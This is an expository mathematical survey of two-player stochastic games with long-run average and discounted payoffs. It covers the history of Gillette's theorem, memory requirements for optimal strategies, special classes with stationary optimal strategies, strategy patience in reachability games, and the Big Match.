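Gurvich and Miltersen also turn the discounted game into a game with no stage payoffs. After scaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, they let play stop after each stage with probability λ. If play stops after a stage with payoff r, it ends at a target with probability r and in a trap otherwise. Player 1's chance of reaching the target equals his discounted payoff. An efficient algorithm for games of reaching a target would thus also solve games with the long-run average payoff.

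### What was wrong with Gillette's proof

According to *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games* (2024), Gillette introduced the turn-based game in 1957 because he had found a game with simultaneous choices that players cannot play optimally without memory. He stated the theorem on pure stationary strategies, but his proof incorrectly extended a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood, as did his argument for irreducible games. Liggett and Lippman corrected the proof in 1969.

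Hardy and Littlewood proved that if the discounted value of a bounded stream of payoffs converges as λ goes to 0, then its plain average converges to the same number. When neither converges, their lower limits can differ. The theorem was hard to find in the form that game theorists use, so Sznajder and Filar (1992) reconstructed a proof in *Some comments on a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood*.

*Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, by Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, gives a sequence of payoffs whose average has a smaller lower limit than its discounted value. The payoff is 1 except in blocks of zeros that run from stage k! to stage 2·k!, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. By the end of a late block, slightly more than half of all payoffs have been 0, so the average falls to just under 1/2 each time, and its lower limit is 1/2. If x is the discounted weight of everything after stage k!, then the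 weight after stage 2·k! is about x², so the block has weight x − x², which is never more than 1/4. The lower limit of the discounted value is 3/4.

A strategy that is optimal for every small λ secures nearly the value v in discounted terms against any opponent. But an opponent who remembers the past could produce a stream like this one, and the discounted guarantee would then not be enough to bound the average. The best-reply lemma solves this problem because it shows that player 2 has a best reply among his pure stationary strategies. When both players use stationary strategies in a game with finitely many states, the discounted value and the average always converge to the same number.

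Nobody disputes the theorem, but accounts of its history differ. Gimbert writes in lecture slides from 2011 that Liggett and Lippman's correction also contained a wrong argument, and that Bewley and Kohlberg proved the theorem in 1978. But Gimbert and Kelmendi (2014), in *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*, credit Liggett and Lippman with the correction and mention no such problem, as do Gurvich and Miltersen.

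### Where the proof fails for simultaneous choices

Most of the proof doesn't need perfect information. When both players choose simultaneously, a stationary pair still determines a Markov chain, and the best-reply lemma still holds. The difficulty is that the matrices in the Shapley equation now have several rows and several columns, so the optimal actions are usually mixed. The players then have infinitely many stationary strategies to consider, and the optimal one can differ for every λ.

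In the two-state game of the first section, player 1's optimal probability of playing Top keeps falling as λ goes to 0, so no single strategy is optimal for all small λ. The discounted value in that game is about 1−√λ for small λ, while the value from state 1 of the three-state game above is about 2−λ. When one pure pair is optimal for all small λ, the value is a ratio of polynomials in λ, so a square root cannot appear.

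The proof also needs finitely many actions, since otherwise there are infinitely many pure stationary strategies. The theorem extends beyond perfect information to games in which both players choose but their separate effects on payoffs and transitions add up. This class includes all games of perfect information, as Thuijsman and Raghavan (1997) note in *Perfect Information Stochastic Games and Related Classes*.

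### Memory is no help to a player who never randomises

The theorem implies that in all finite games, including those with simultaneous choices, a player restricted to pure strategies gains nothing from memory. Flesch and colleagues proved in 2001 that some pure stationary strategy guarantees him at least as much, from every starting state, as any pure strategy that uses the whole history.

An opponent who knows player 1's pure strategy can predict every action it prescribes, so the strategy guarantees the same amount whether player 2 chooses at the same time or after seeing player 1's action. Flesch and colleagues therefore split each stage in two, so that player 1 chooses first and player 2 then replies, and double the payoffs to make up for the extra stages. This gives a game of perfect information, in which player 1 has an optimal pure stationary strategy. That strategy guarantees the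 same amount in the original game, where no pure strategy can guarantee more.

Their example has two states. In state 2, player 1 can either receive 0 and return to state 1, or receive 1 and stay. In state 1 both players choose:

| State 1 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5, stay in state 1 | 4, move to state 2 |
| Bottom | 0, stay in state 1 | 6, stay in state 1 |

If player 1 always plays Top and always returns from state 2, player 2 replies with Right, and the payoffs alternate between 4 and 0. This guarantees player 1 an average of 2, and no pure strategy can guarantee more, even with memory. He can guarantee 3 without memory by playing Top with probability 0.6 instead. Against Left, he earns 0.6 × 5 = 3 per stage. Against Right, he earns 4.8 on average for each visit to state 1, and a visit to state 2 follows with probability 0.6, so he averages 4.8/1.6 = 3. Player 2 can hold him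 to 3 by playing Left and Right with equal probability, so 3 is the value.

Flesch and colleagues extend the argument to a player who may randomise, but only with a finite list of mixed actions in each state. We can treat each mixed action on the list as a pure action in a new game, with expected payoffs and averaged transition probabilities. The theorem on pure strategies then shows that, among strategies that use only the listed actions, some stationary strategy is at least as good as any other. This covers every strategy that depends only on a fixed number of recent stages, because there are finitely many recent histories and so finitely many mixed actions. Memory or a clock can therefore beat stationary play only if the player uses infinitely many different mixed actions.

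### From one decision-maker to two

Proving that a single player needs no memory is usually much easier than proving it for two opponents, and in games of perfect information the easier proof is often enough. Suppose that, under a given rule for scoring plays, the player in every finite one-player game has an optimal pure stationary strategy, whether he maximises or minimises. *Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences* (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2016) shows that both players then have optimal pure stationary strategies in every finite two-player game of perfect information under the same rule.

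Finite Markov decision processes have optimal pure stationary strategies for the long-run average, so this gives a second proof of the perfect-information theorem. The players' preferences don't need to come from a numerical payoff. An ordering of the possible outcomes is enough, even if some outcomes can't be compared.

The result also holds within certain smaller classes of games, such as games without chance moves, which matters for some objectives. For example, suppose every state has a number, called its priority, and player 1 wins if the highest priority that ever occurs is even. Gimbert and Zielonka note that pure stationary strategies are enough for this objective in games without chance moves, but not in general.

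A small one-player example shows why memory can matter. Play passes through a state with priority 2 or 3, each with probability 1/2, and then reaches a state with priority 0 where player 1 chooses. He can stop, after which no higher priority occurs, or gamble, which leads to priority 4 or 5 with equal probability. If he remembers which priority he saw first, he stops after a 2 and gambles after a 3, and wins with probability 3/4. Without memory he wins with probability 1/2, whatever he does.

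Checking every one-player game can be laborious, and Gimbert and Kelmendi avoid it with two conditions on the scoring rule alone. The rule is shift-invariant if adding or removing a finite beginning never changes the payoff. It is submixing if cutting two plays into finite pieces and interleaving them never gives a higher payoff than the better of the two. If a rule meets both conditions, player 1 has an optimal pure stationary strategy in every finite game of perfect information.

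The limit superior of the average payoff meets both conditions, since the average of an interleaved play lies between the averages of its two parts. Submixing means, roughly, that player 1 can't gain by alternating between two ways of playing, so he may as well keep to the better one. In the proof, Gimbert and Kelmendi first construct strategies that stay near-optimal after every history. Whenever a player's strategy, given the history so far, guarantees him much less than the value of the current state, he restarts it as if the game had just begun. Shift-invariance makes the earlier play irrelevant to the payoff, and with probability 1 he restarts only finitely many times.

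Submixing favours player 1. The reverse condition, inverse-submixing, can also help him. Under it, an interleaved play is never worth less than the worse of its two parts, so player 2 gains nothing from alternating. Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, describe a later theorem of Gimbert and Kelmendi that uses this condition. If the rule is shift-invariant and inverse-submixing, and player 1 has optimal finite-memory strategies in all one-player games, he also has them in all two-player games of perfect information, though he may need more memory.

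Player 1 remembers the last action player 2 took in each of player 2's states and plays as if player 2 will always repeat these actions. When player 2 changes an action, player 1 switches to his reply to the new combination of actions, and he resumes the old reply if player 2 changes back. If player 2 has k states with at most d actions in each, and player 1 needs p bits of memory against each fixed combination, he needs about k·log₂d + dᵏ·p bits in total. With k = 10, d = 2 and p = 0, this is 10 bits, or 1,024 memory states.

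### When the single player has to randomise

With p = 0, player 1 needs no memory against any fixed opponent. By Gimbert and Zielonka's theorem, he also needs none against an opponent who is free to choose a strategy, provided that player 1's memoryless strategies are pure and that player 2's are too when player 2 plays alone. Dantam and Mayr show that this fails when the memoryless strategies have to be random.

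In some games, each move gives a list of numbers, and player 1 wins if the long-run average of every number in the list is positive. In one such game, each round starts with player 2 choosing (+1, −1) or (−1, +1). Player 1 chooses one of the same two pairs, from a state that doesn't depend on player 2's choice, and then both numbers go up by 1/4. If player 2 chooses (+1, −1) with a fixed probability of 0.3, player 1 can choose it with probability 0.7. The choices then cancel on average, and the added 1/4 makes both averages positive.

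Against an opponent who knows his strategy, player 1 can't win with any fixed probability. Player 2 always chooses the pair that player 1 chooses at least half the time, and one of the two numbers then falls by at least 3/4 per round on average. With two memory states, player 1 wins for certain by remembering player 2's choice and making the opposite one.

Dantam and Mayr construct games with k such pairs of numbers in which player 1 needs at least 2ᵏ memory states, even if he randomises and keeps his memory private. The exponential growth in Gimbert and Kelmendi's construction is therefore unavoidable in general. Player 1 needs memory because his opponent can change how often he chooses each action. If the opponent's strategy were fixed, he would choose each action with a stable frequency, which player 1 could match with a fixed probability.

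Other objectives need much less memory. In a mean-payoff-parity game, player 1 wins if the long-run average payoff is positive and the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. If he plays alone and may randomise, he has an optimal strategy without memory, whereas a pure strategy can need exponentially many memory states. Against an opponent, Dantam and Mayr prove that a randomising player needs at most as many memory states as there are even priorities, and that some games require that many.

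If the average payoff only has to be at least 0, even a single player may need infinite memory. Suppose he stays in a state with priority 1 and payoff 0, and can visit a state with priority 2, receiving −1 for each visit. He must visit infinitely often, but so rarely that the visits don't lower the long-run average, for example at stages 2, 4, 8, 16, .... A stationary strategy with a positive probability of visiting makes the average negative, and finite memory does no better. With a clock he needs no memory here, because he can use the stage number to decide when to visit.

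Dantam and Mayr's most extreme example is a shift-invariant objective for which both players have optimal memoryless randomised strategies in every one-player game. In some two-player games with this objective, player 1 still needs infinite memory to play optimally, even though the games have no chance moves and he may randomise.

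## Which other restrictions on the rules make stationary strategies good enough?

Perfect information limits who may choose in each state. Other restrictions let both players choose at the same time but limit what their choices can affect. They have to deal with the difficulty of the earlier sections, that a strategy which is optimal for small λ can become worthless in the limit when the probability of some important action shrinks to 0. In the finite games below, both players have stationary strategies with these guarantees for the long-run average:

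| Class | Restriction | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Single controller | The same player alone determines the transitions in every state | Optimal, often mixed |
| Switching control | In each state, one of the players alone determines the transitions | Optimal, often mixed |
| Additive | The players' effects on payoffs and on transitions add up | Optimal and pure |
| Separable | Payoffs are a state part plus an action part, and transitions ignore the current state | Optimal, with the same mixed action in every state |
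| Product, aperiodic | Each player moves only his own component of the state | Optimal, often mixed |
| Recursive | All payoffs are 0 until play reaches an absorbing state | ε-optimal, often mixed |

### When one player controls the transitions

Vrieze's *Stochastic Games, Practical Motivation and the Orderfield Property for Special Classes* motivates single-controller games with an inspector who travels between sites to catch an offender. In a small version, player 2 is the inspector and player 1 is a smuggler. Each day both choose site A or site B, and the inspector loses 1 if they choose different sites. Site B is on a hill, so the inspector also loses 0.4 whenever he moves from A to B. The state is the inspector's site from the day before.

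| | Inspector was at A, goes to A | Inspector was at A, goes to B | Inspector was at B, goes to A | Inspector was at B, goes to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler at A | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Smuggler at B | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

This game is not unichain, because the inspector can stay at either site for ever. For every λ, it is optimal for him to choose each site with probability 1/2, because he has to make the smuggler indifferent between the sites. The climb and the value of the next state depend only on where the inspector goes, so they add the same expected amount to both of the smuggler's options. The options can therefore differ only in the chance of a miss, which does not depend on λ.

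The smuggler has to make the inspector indifferent, and the climb and the next state matter to the inspector. By the Shapley equation, the smuggler should choose A with probability 0.4−0.1λ if the inspector was at A, and 0.6−0.1λ if the inspector was at B. As λ goes to 0, these probabilities tend to 0.4 and 0.6. The smuggler can safely use these limits because he doesn't affect the transitions. If the inspector plays a fixed stationary strategy, the states follow the same Markov chain for every λ, so the ergodic classes cannot change in the limit. The limit theorem for discounted payoffs then shows that the smuggler's guarantee still holds.

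The value is 0.6 per day. Against the smuggler's limit strategy, the inspector loses 0.6 a day if he stays at A or at B forever, and he loses 0.8 and 0.4 on alternate days if he changes site every day.

In general, λ affects the controller's optimal mixed action only by determining which actions it uses. There are finitely many sets of actions to choose from, so one stationary strategy of the controller is optimal for all small λ. Stern proved in a 1975 thesis that both players have optimal stationary strategies for the long-run average in these games. Parthasarathy and Raghavan (1981), in *An orderfield property for stochastic games when one player controls transition probabilities*, showed that if the payoffs and transition probabilities are rational, the games have rational values and rational optimal strategies.

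The restriction also makes the games easier to compute. In general, the conditions for a guarantee multiply two sets of unknowns, player 1's probabilities α(z, i) and the values v(z′) of the next states. If only player 2 affects the transitions, these products disappear. For a discounted game, Vrieze maximises the sum of all v(z) subject to

v(z) ≤ λ·Σ r(z, i, j)·α(z, i) + (1−λ)·Σ p(z′ | z, j)·v(z′)

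for every state z and every action j of player 2, where the first sum runs over player 1's actions and the second over the next states. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. A somewhat larger linear programme solves the game with the long-run average payoff.

### Control that passes from one player to the other

In a switching-control game, one player controls the transitions in each state, but that player can differ from state to state. Vrieze's example is a country with two parties, where a party's chance of winning the next presidency depends only on how the current president behaves. The game theorist Maschler suggested the class at a workshop in 1978, and Filar (1981) proved in *Ordered Field Property for Stochastic Games When the Player Who Controls Transitions* that both players have optimal stationary strategies.

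The two parts of the inspection argument now apply to each player in different states. In the states he controls, a player has an optimal mixed action that stays the same for all small λ. In the other states, his optimal mixed action may change as λ goes to 0, but it does not affect the transitions. Against any fixed stationary strategy of the opponent, he therefore faces the same Markov chain for all small λ, and his limit strategy is optimal for the long-run average.

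To show that the controller's action converges as λ approaches 0, Filar uses a theorem of Shapley and Snow, which says that every matrix game has optimal mixed actions that can be found by choosing a suitable square submatrix and solving linear equations. A finite game has only finitely many ways to choose one submatrix in each state, and each choice gives a formula for the discounted value that is a ratio of polynomials in λ. Since the value is continuous in λ, one of these formulas must be correct for all λ near 0. The value therefore cannot contain a term in √λ, as it does in the two-state game of the first section. In that game, play leaves state 1 only if player 1 chooses Top and player 2 chooses Right, so neither player controls the transitions alone.

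Vrieze computes the solution by fixing one player's mixed actions in the states that player controls, which leaves a single-controller game. The solution of that game gives the mixed actions for the next round, and the procedure ends after finitely many rounds.

### When the players' influences add up

In the next class, both players may influence the transitions out of the same state. Vrieze's example is two fishing companies. Each company's catch reduces next year's stock by its own amount, and each company's profit depends on its own catch. In general, the payoff is r₁(z, i) + r₂(z, j) and the transition probability is p₁(z′ | z, i) + p₂(z′ | z, j). It is as if a lottery at each stage decided whose action determines the next state.

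Raghavan, Tijs and Vrieze (1985), in *On Stochastic Games with Additive Reward and Transition Structure*, proved that both players have pure optimal stationary strategies. Each entry of the matrix in the Shapley equation is a number that depends on player 1's action plus a number that depends on player 2's:

[λ·r₁(z, i) + (1−λ)·Σ p₁(z′ | z, i)·v(z′)] + [λ·r₂(z, j) + (1−λ)·Σ p₂(z′ | z, j)·v(z′)].

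Player 1's best action is the one with the largest first bracket, whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best action is the one with the smallest second bracket, so neither has a reason to randomise. The rest of the proof is the same as for perfect information. There are finitely many pure stationary pairs, so one pair is optimal for all small λ and for the long-run average. Thuijsman and Raghavan point out that games of perfect information, which are all additive, are also switching-control games. In switching-control games, optimal strategies may have to be mixed because both players can still affect the payoff in the same state.

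### When the state has no lasting effect

In a separable game, the payoff is r(z) + r(i, j), where r(z) depends only on the state and r(i, j) only on the actions. The players have the same actions in every state, and the probabilities of the next state depend on those actions but not on the current state. These games come from Parthasarathy, Tijs and Vrieze (1984), *Stochastic games with state independent transitions and separable rewards*, and from earlier work by Sobel.

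Suppose the actions pay 1 for Top against Left or Bottom against Right, and 0 otherwise. There is a good state, in which player 1 receives an extra 2, and a bad state with no extra. After Top against Left the next state is good with probability 1/2, and after any other pair it is bad. We can credit each extra payment to the actions that led to the good state. Top against Left is then worth 1 + ½·2 = 2, and the players face the same matrix at every stage:

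| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

Its value is 2/3, and each player secures this by playing his first action with probability 1/3 in both states. Over n stages, this bookkeeping misplaces only the extra payment at the first stage and the one after the last stage, so it doesn't affect the long-run average. In general, the long-run value is the same from every state and equals

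val[ r(i, j) + Σ p(z′ | i, j)·r(z′) ].

A player can therefore ignore the state. He can also do so in the discounted game, with the sum in this matrix multiplied by 1−λ.

### Rational data and rational values

A class of games has the ordered-field property if the values and some optimal strategies always lie in the same ordered field as the data. In practice, this means that rational payoffs, transition probabilities and discount rates give rational solutions. The four classes above all have this property, but stochastic games in general don't. For example, the two-state game of the first section has whole-number payoffs, but its discounted value for λ = 1/2 is 1/(1+√½) = 2−√2, which is irrational.

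An example by Raghavan and colleagues shows that the long-run average value can also be irrational. In each of two states, both players choose the number 1 or 2. Player 1 receives 0 if both choose 1 and loses 1 if the choices differ. If both choose 2, he receives 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. A fair coin then picks one of the players, and the next state is the number that player chose. The value from either state is 12√30 − 66, about −0.273. The transitions are additive but the payoffs are not, so additive transitions alone do not guarantee rational values.

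This game nevertheless has optimal stationary strategies, because the λ-free equation of the second section has a solution with g ≈ −0.273, v(1) = 0 and v(2) ≈ −0.091. In these strategies, player 1 chooses the number 1 with probability about 0.74 in state 1 and 0.65 in state 2. So a game can have good stationary strategies even if its value is irrational. A game can also have a rational value without having good stationary strategies, as in the Big Match, whose value is 1/2. Raghavan and colleagues suspected that additive transitions always give optimal stationary strategies, but in 1985 they had no proof.

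The two properties often occur together because the same restrictions produce both. If finitely many systems of linear equations are enough to find the optimal strategies for all small λ, the solutions are rational and the strategies cannot keep changing as λ goes to 0.

Vrieze explains that rational solutions matter most for the long-run average. A computer can find them exactly in finitely many steps but can only approximate irrational ones, and a small rounding error in a strategy may change the long-run average drastically. In the two-state game, for example, a player who rounds a tiny probability of Top down to 0 loses everything.

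Mathematicians don't have a complete description of the games with this property. *A class of stochastic games with ordered field property* (Vrieze, Tijs and colleagues, 1990) shows that it holds for discounted games with two states in which one player controls the payoffs. *Orderfield property of mixtures of stochastic games* (Krishnamurthy, Parthasarathy and Ravindran, 2010) gives conditions under which a game keeps the property when different groups of its states belong to different classes.

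### When each player moves on his own map

In a product game, the state is a pair (s₁, s₂), and each player's actions affect only his own component. The payoff may depend on both components and both actions in any way. A single-controller game is the special case in which one player's component has only one possible value.

Flesch, Schoenmakers and Vrieze (2007), in *Stochastic Games on a Product State Space*, illustrate the class with an example in which both players can make an irreversible move. Player 1 can go back and forth between positions 1 and 2, and from position 2 he can also move to position 3, which he can never leave. Player 2 starts in position 1 and can move to position 2 for good. Apart from the stages at which someone makes an irreversible move, which don't affect the long-run average, the payoffs are:

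| | Player 2 in position 1 | Player 2 in position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 in position 1 or 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Player 1 in position 3 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 does best to let player 2 move first. As long as player 2 is in position 1, player 1 stays out of position 3 and earns 2. Once player 2 has moved, player 1 goes to position 3 and earns 1. If player 1 went there first, player 2 would stay in position 1 and player 1 would earn 0. So player 2 moves at once, and the value is 1 from every state except (3, 1), where it is 0. Neither player needs memory, because the current state shows who has already moved.

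Flesch and colleagues prove that both players have optimal stationary strategies in every aperiodic product game. They divide each player's map into regions within which he can travel from any position to any other. Each player changes region only finitely often, so play eventually settles in one pair of regions. If the players could never leave that pair, the game would have the same value from all the pair's states, and Flesch and colleagues treat this value as the pair's payoff.

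Suppose staying in a pair of regions would give player 1 less than the value of the whole game there. Flesch and colleagues show that he then has a position and an action that let him leave his region without lowering the expected value, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 has no influence on his movements, so he can reach that position and leave on his own. If staying is good enough, he plays well inside the pair instead. Player 2 has the same options, and each player's rule depends only on the current state.

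A region is aperiodic if a player who randomises among all moves that keep him inside it could be anywhere in it after some fixed number of moves. If both players had to move round cycles of the same length, their relative positions would never change, and the value could differ between states in the same pair of regions. Flesch, Schoenmakers and Vrieze (2008), in *Stochastic Games on a Product State Space: The Periodic Case*, show that periodic games also have exact equilibria, which in a zero-sum game consist of optimal strategies.

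### Games that pay only at the end

A recursive game pays 0 at every stage until play reaches an absorbing state, which pays a fixed amount at every stage from then on. The long-run average payoff is therefore that amount, or 0 if play never reaches an absorbing state. Everett proved in *Recursive Games* (1957) that every finite recursive game has a value and that both players have ε-optimal stationary strategies. *Recursive matrix games* contains a second proof, by induction.

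The proof is short if no payoff is negative. Let player 1 use an optimal stationary strategy of the discounted game with a small λ. Before absorption the stage payoff is 0, so whatever player 2 does,

vλ(z) ≤ (1−λ)·(expected vλ of the next state).

Applying this inequality repeatedly introduces another factor of 1−λ at each stage. Plays that never reach an absorbing state contribute nothing in the limit, because the product of these factors tends to 0. The remaining plays contribute at most their final payoff. Player 1 therefore secures at least vλ(z) in the original game, and vλ(z) approaches the value as λ goes to 0.

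Player 2 even has an exactly optimal stationary strategy in such a game. In each state, he plays optimally in the matrix game whose entries are the expected values of the next state, so the value never rises on average. This is enough for optimality because he loses nothing if play never ends.

When payoffs have both signs, endless play, which gives a payoff of 0, can be good or bad for a player depending on the state. A player in a state with negative value would like play to go on for ever, but chance may take him to a state with positive value, where he has to avoid endless play. Everett's theorem also covers these games.

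Recursive games do not have the ordered-field property. According to *Beyond Optimality* (Asadi, Brice and Henzinger, 2026), every real root of a polynomial with integer coefficients is the value of some recursive game with a single non-absorbing state.

### Hide or run

In a reachability game, player 1 receives 1 if play reaches a target and 0 otherwise. The standard example is the hide-or-run game. Player 1 hides behind a rock and wants to get home dry, and player 2 has one snowball. At each stage player 1 hides or runs while player 2 waits or throws:

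| | Wait | Throw |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | both try again | player 1 gets home dry |
| Run | player 1 gets home dry | player 2 hits him |

This is Renault's game from the first section with different names. Player 1 gets home with probability at least 1−ε by running with probability ε at every stage, so the value is 1.

But no strategy makes success certain, since player 2 can throw at the first stage when player 1 might run. As ε goes to 0, the ε-optimal strategies converge to hiding forever, which guarantees no positive probability of success.

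All payoffs before absorption are 0, so they are trivially additive, but the transitions are not additive because the effect of running depends on whether player 2 throws. Additive payoffs alone therefore do not guarantee that an optimal strategy exists.

### How small the probabilities can get

Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2015), in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives*, measure a stationary strategy by its patience, which is 1 divided by the smallest positive probability it uses. A strategy whose smallest positive probability is 0.01 therefore has patience 100. Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen (2009), in *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, showed that the required patience can grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the game.

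Such numbers arise, for example, when player 1 must succeed on n levels of the hide-or-run game in a row to get home. He loses if he is hit on any level, and he returns to level 1 if he hides while player 2 waits. Let pₖ be the probability that he runs on level k.

Suppose player 2 throws on level k and waits on all others. Each time player 1 reaches level k, he loses with probability pₖ, gets home with probability about pₖ₊₁·pₖ₊₂·…·pₙ, and otherwise falls back and tries again. To keep his risk near ε, he must therefore keep pₖ to at most about ε times that product. From the top level down, the probabilities are at most about ε, ε², ε⁴, ε⁸ and so on, with the exponent doubling at each level.

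With three levels and ε = 0.01, player 1 runs with probabilities 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.00000001 on levels 3, 2 and 1, and his probability of losing is at most about 1 percent. With ten levels, his probability of running on level 1 is 10⁻¹⁰²⁴. The strategy is stationary, but if player 2 always waits, even the three-level game takes about 10¹⁴ attempts on average.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that doubly exponential patience is the right bound for both players, even though the player trying to avoid the target always has an exactly optimal stationary strategy. Even in games with one non-absorbing state, the patience may need to grow exponentially with the number of actions.

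### Doing strictly better than the value

In the hide-or-run game, player 1 can make his chance of getting home as close to 1 as he likes, so every strategy of player 2 is optimal, including never throwing. But some strategies are better than others because they keep player 1's chance strictly below 1 whatever he does. In an example from Asadi and colleagues, player 2 throws with probability 1/4 at the first stage, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. If player 1 never runs, there is a probability of about 0.578 that player 2 never throws, and then player 1 never gets home. If player 1 ever runs, player 2 may hit him. Player 1 can still bring his chance as close to 1 as he likes by hiding for a long time before he runs.

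Asadi and colleagues call a strategy hyperoptimal if it gives a player strictly more than the value against every strategy of the opponent. If one player has such a strategy, the other has no optimal strategy.

They show that a hyperoptimal strategy needs infinite memory. Against a strategy with finitely many memory states, the opponent faces a finite Markov decision process and has an exact best reply, which holds the player to the value or less. This argument assumes the opponent can track the player's memory state and the player has no clock. With a clock, player 2 needs no memory in the hide-or-run game, because his probabilities depend only on the stage number.

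A secret coin toss works as well. Before play starts, player 2 tosses a fair coin. After heads he never throws, and after tails he throws with probability 1/2 at every stage. If player 1 never runs, he gets home only after tails, so with probability 1/2. If player 1 hides for n stages and then runs, he fails only if the coin came up tails, player 2 has not yet thrown, and player 2 throws as he runs. This has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺², which is small for large n but never 0. The coin result is a private memory with two states, and player 2's strategy in each state is memoryless.

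Asadi and colleagues prove that such coins are always enough in recursive games with a single non-absorbing state, and in recursive games where the player who seeks a hyperoptimal strategy never receives a positive payoff, as is the case for player 2 in any reachability game. In both classes, if the player has a hyperoptimal strategy, he can get one by mixing two optimal memoryless strategies. Before the game, he secretly tosses one coin for each non-absorbing state to decide which of the two strategies he will use in that state throughout.

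In the hide-or-run game, the mixture works because no reply is best against both strategies. Against an opponent who throws with probability 1/2 at each stage, player 1 can get home for certain only by hiding for ever, which gives him nothing against an opponent who never throws. Asadi and colleagues show that when there is only one non-absorbing state, a hyperoptimal strategy exists exactly when the player has a memoryless optimal strategy that stalls play in this way. A linear programme can test this, so a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a player can secure strictly more than a given rational number.

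A player may lack a hyperoptimal strategy even if his opponent has no optimal one. Suppose the snowball is explosive, so that player 1 gets 1/2 instead of 1 when player 2 throws while he hides. The value is now 1/2, but player 1 cannot guarantee exactly that much. Player 2 can again wait until the first time player 1 runs with positive probability p and throw then, which leaves player 1 with (1−p)/2.

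But player 1 can always get at least 1/2 if he knows player 2's strategy. If player 2 throws with probability above 1/2 at every stage, player 1 hides forever, and player 2 is certain to throw eventually. Otherwise, at some stage player 2 throws with probability at most 1/2, and player 1 hides until that stage and then runs. Whether the coin-toss result extends to all recursive games is still open.

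## Why does every strategy without memory fail in the Big Match?

In recursive games, the payoff is zero until play reaches an absorbing state, and stationary strategies are always enough for near-optimal play. The Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957, has only one non-absorbing state, but its payoffs before absorption can be nonzero. Because of this difference, no stationary or Markov strategy can guarantee player 1 more than the lowest possible long-run average payoff.

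### The rules

At each stage player 2 picks 0 or 1. Player 1, who can't see the choice, either continues or stops:

| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1, play goes on | 0, play goes on |
| Stop | 0 for ever | 1 for ever |

Hansen and colleagues describe player 1 as predicting player 2's number. He continues when he predicts 0 and stops when he predicts 1, and a correct prediction earns him a payoff of 1. The first time he predicts 1, the result becomes his payoff at every later stage too. Player 1 alone decides when to stop, but the payoff he then keeps depends on player 2's number at that stage.

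Papers describe the Big Match differently. Renault puts the stopping action in the top row, and Flesch and colleagues put it in the bottom row. In *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, by Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, player 1 hides one or two pebbles and player 2 guesses the number. Hiding one pebble stops the game. The payoffs are −1 and 1, so the value of 0 in that paper corresponds to 1/2 in the table above.

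Player 2 can hold player 1's expected long-run average payoff to 1/2 with a stationary strategy, by tossing a fair coin at every stage to pick his number. At each stage where player 1 continues, he gets 1 or 0 with equal probability, and when he stops, he gets 1 forever or 0 forever with equal probability. His expected payoff is therefore 1/2 at every stage, whatever he does.

With Markov strategies, player 1 can guarantee only 0, while player 2 can keep player 1's payoff to at most 1/2. Thuijsman explains that because of this gap, it was long unclear whether the game has a value. Blackwell and Ferguson closed the gap in 1968 with a strategy for player 1 that reacts to player 2's past choices and guarantees at least 1/2 − ε for any ε > 0.

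### The discounted game and its limit

By the Shapley equation, the discounted value v is the value of this matrix game:

| | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | λ + (1−λ)v | (1−λ)v |
| Stop | 0 | 1 |

Player 2's coin shows that v is at most 1/2, so we try v = 1/2. If player 1 stops with probability x, he expects (1−x)(1+λ)/2 against 0 and (1−x)(1−λ)/2 + x against 1. The two are equal when x = λ(1−x), which gives

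x = λ/(1+λ),

and both are then 1/2. The value is thus 1/2 for every λ, and player 1's only optimal stationary strategy is to stop with probability λ/(1+λ) at each stage.

With λ = 0.01, player 1 stops with probability 1/101 at each stage. If player 2 always picks 0, player 1 earns 1 per stage for an average of 100 stages, then stops and earns 0 forever. The stages before he stops carry half of the discounted weight on average, so his payoff is 1/2. If player 2 always picks 1, player 1 earns 0 until he stops and 1 from then on, so his payoff is again 1/2.

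As λ goes to 0, the probability of stopping also goes to 0, so the limit strategy always continues. It guarantees only 0, because player 2 can pick 1 at every stage. The payoff disappears in the limit, as in the two-state game. When player 2 always picks 1, half of the discounted weight falls on the state that pays 1 for ever, however small λ is, but play never reaches that state under the limit strategy.

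### No stationary strategy guarantees anything

In the two-state game of the first section, player 1 could recover from the same problem by fixing a small positive probability instead of letting it go to 0. In the Big Match this doesn't work. A stationary strategy of player 1 is a single number x, the probability that he stops at each stage, and player 2 has a reply in either case:

- If x = 0, player 2 always picks 1, and player 1 earns 0 at every stage.
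- If x is positive, player 2 always picks 0. Player 1 is certain to stop sooner or later, and then earns 0 for ever.

Every stationary strategy therefore guarantees exactly 0, the lowest payoff in the game. A smaller x only makes player 1 stop later. With x = 0.001, he earns 1 per stage for an average of 999 stages before he stops, but a finite number of stages has no effect on the long-run average.

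In the two-state game, play could leave the first state only for one that player 1 liked, so he lost almost nothing by threatening player 2 with a small chance of leaving. The threat is riskier in the Big Match, because stopping punishes player 2 for picking 1 but ruins player 1 if player 2 picks 0.

### A game of known length

If player 1 knows that the game will last n stages, he can guarantee 1/2 with a Markov strategy. In the strategy given by Hansen and colleagues, he stops with probability 1/(k+1) when k stages remain, counting the current one. This probability rises from 1/(n+1) at the first stage to 1/2 at the last.

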